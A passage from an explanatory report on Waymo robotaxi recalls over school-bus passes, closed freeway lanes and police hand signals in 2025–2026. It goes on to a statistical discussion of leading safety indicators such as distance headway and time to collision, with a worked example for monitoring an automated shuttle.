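| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo found the first case through its own monitoring, but the update took eight weeks to reach every car. According to NHTSA, Waymo's ADS was driving about two million miles a week during that period, so it covered some 16 million miles before the update was complete.

The school district in Austin had documented 19 illegal passes of school buses and asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. NHTSA asked the company in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025). A pause of a few hours a day would have been a sensible temporary measure until there was evidence that the fix worked.

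More incidents followed the update. On 12 January 2026, a remote agent wrongly told a car that a bus had no active signals. According to the NTSB, five human drivers also passed the bus, but a software fault can recur in thousands of cars. Two days later, Austin's school district reported a Waymo car passing a bus that served pupils with special needs.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy was adequate. It covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents the regulator had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

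The fix may still have reduced incidents, because the period after it was much longer. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks. Roughly 50 weeks passed between the end of the update and the query, or about 38 excluding school holidays. If incidents had continued at a constant weekly rate, 81% would have come after the update. The rate could have fallen by three quarters and still left just over half of the incidents in the later period. If the fleet grew, the rate per vehicle could have fallen even further.

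A complete fix, however, should have left almost no incidents with the original cause. NHTSA therefore needs to find out whether the later incidents had the same cause or others, such as wrong answers from remote staff. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the public cannot calculate a rate because the total number of incidents is confidential. It also quotes Waymo's reply that the cars have received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a count of all approaches to stopped buses, because a citation requires someone to record the event and pursue it.

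### Closed freeway lanes

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), also filed by Waymo, covers 3,871 vehicles and lists 13 events involving freeway construction zones. On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

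The recall remedy made the cars better at recognising construction zones, gave these zones more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and slowed the cars when they might be inside one. Waymo also improved its information about planned works and gave remote staff more ways to help. It began returning cars to freeways on 25 June.

The events resumed in the autumn. Rivers reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In another incident, a Waymo car briefly used the shoulder to try to pass police who were holding back traffic. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, Hogan explains that during such a "traffic break", a patrol car weaves slowly across all lanes so that crews ahead can clear the road. A car that gets past the patrol car may reach people who believe the road is empty.

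California's motor vehicle department imposed its November freeway ban because vehicles had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. The state had expanded its data collection and enforcement powers in April (California State Assembly, 2026). Waymo suspended freeway driving nationwide, then filed two recalls on 19 November.

Rivers gives 4,488 vehicles for the November recalls, apparently the whole driverless fleet. The Machine Record lists a press report that gives 3,871. That figure matches Waymo's 2 July filing on construction zones and probably came from it.

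Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The company also says its cars outperform comparable human drivers. The ban could be justified even if both statements are true. With 95% confidence, eleven entries without a collision rule out only a risk above 24% per entry, so as many as one entry in five could still lead to a collision. If regulators waited for a clear signal in the crash rate, they would act only after cars had hit road workers.

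### Hand signals and the limits of the evidence

The second November recall concerned junctions where police or emergency staff direct traffic by hand. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and a collision occurred. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, two weeks before filing the recall. It was still working on a remedy for closed lanes when it filed.

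The official documents and press reports allow only a partial diagnosis of Waymo's failures:

| Failure | Cause, as far as established | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Prediction and planning: the car judged that it was blocking the bus | Why tests before release did not catch the interaction |
| School bus, 12 January 2026 | Supervision: a remote agent gave a wrong answer | Why the car could not identify the signals itself |
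| Phoenix ramps, April 2026 | Perception: the cars did not recognise closure signs | Whether they had data on the planned closures |
| Bay Area cones, May 2026 | Planning, perception or both | How much each contributed |
| Closed lanes, autumn 2026 | Not established | Whether the June remedy failed or a different fault appeared |
| Hand signals, 2026 | The car lost sight of the officer | Whether perception lost track of the officer or planning dropped the instruction |

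Missing road data may have contributed in Phoenix, since the roadworks were planned and Waymo later improved its information about such works. But better data alone would not have been enough for the cars that drove between visible cones.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a May 2026 recall of cars that, on faster roads, could detect a possibly impassable flooded lane and slow down without stopping. In those cases, perception worked correctly but the planned response was wrong.

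### Leading indicators

Crashes and injuries are lagging indicators because they are measured only after harm has happened. Leading indicators, such as near misses and short following distances, are meant to reveal rising risk earlier. They are useful only if they are linked to real crashes.

In October 2026 the European Commission presented a test of that link to the UN working group on automated driving, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. It used SHRP2, a large American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. The data contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The analysis measured how well each indicator separated crashes from normal driving:

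| Indicator | Definition | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Distance headway | Distance to the vehicle ahead | 0.883 |
| Time to collision | Distance divided by closing speed | 0.832 |

The area under the curve is the probability that an indicator ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect indicator scores 1.

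Distance headway can reveal a danger that time to collision misses. If the shuttle follows a van at 5 m and both travel at 50 km/h, the gap is not closing, so time to collision gives no warning. Yet the shuttle would hit the van if the van braked hard. Time to collision is more useful when the shuttle approaches a stationary van at 50 km/h, because a 40 m gap looks comfortable but the shuttle would cover it in 2.9 s. Distance headway also does not account for speed, and a gap of 5 m is normal in a slow queue. An operator should therefore use both measures, or compare the gap with the safe distance at the current speed.

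An indicator with a score of 0.883 can still be poor at predicting individual crashes. That score is consistent with a threshold that flags 80% of crashes and 20% of normal driving. If one in 100,000 stretches of driving ends in a crash, then over 10 million stretches the threshold would flag 80 of the 100 crashes, along with about two million harmless stretches. The indicator is more useful for comparing software versions or spotting a trend across a fleet.

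The scores also come from human drivers. Fatigue and phone use can make people follow too closely but do not affect an ADS, so its crashes may have different warning signs. The Commission plans to extend the analysis to more datasets and to collect field data. Tests on automated fleets would be the most valuable addition.

Neither indicator covers a pedestrian hidden behind parked vans, so the shuttle needs others for its own hazards. One candidate is the share of hidden-pedestrian encounters that require braking harder than 4 m/s². Ten shuttles that each drive 200 km a day have about 200 hidden-pedestrian encounters a day in total. If the share that require hard braking rises from 1% to 2%, the monthly count doubles from about 60 to 120, too large a change to be due to chance. By comparison, if the same ten shuttles had serious collisions at exactly their limit of one per 40 million km,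 they would have one about every 55 years.

The operator should also count the encounters. If they rise from 200 to 400 a day, the safety case's assumption of 0.1 per km no longer holds, and the operator can find this out within days. Counts of hard braking need a second check because they also fall when the shuttle stops detecting people. Comparing the shuttle's log with recordings from the roadside camera at the crossing would show whether a month with less hard braking was safer or whether the shuttle had missed more pedestrians.
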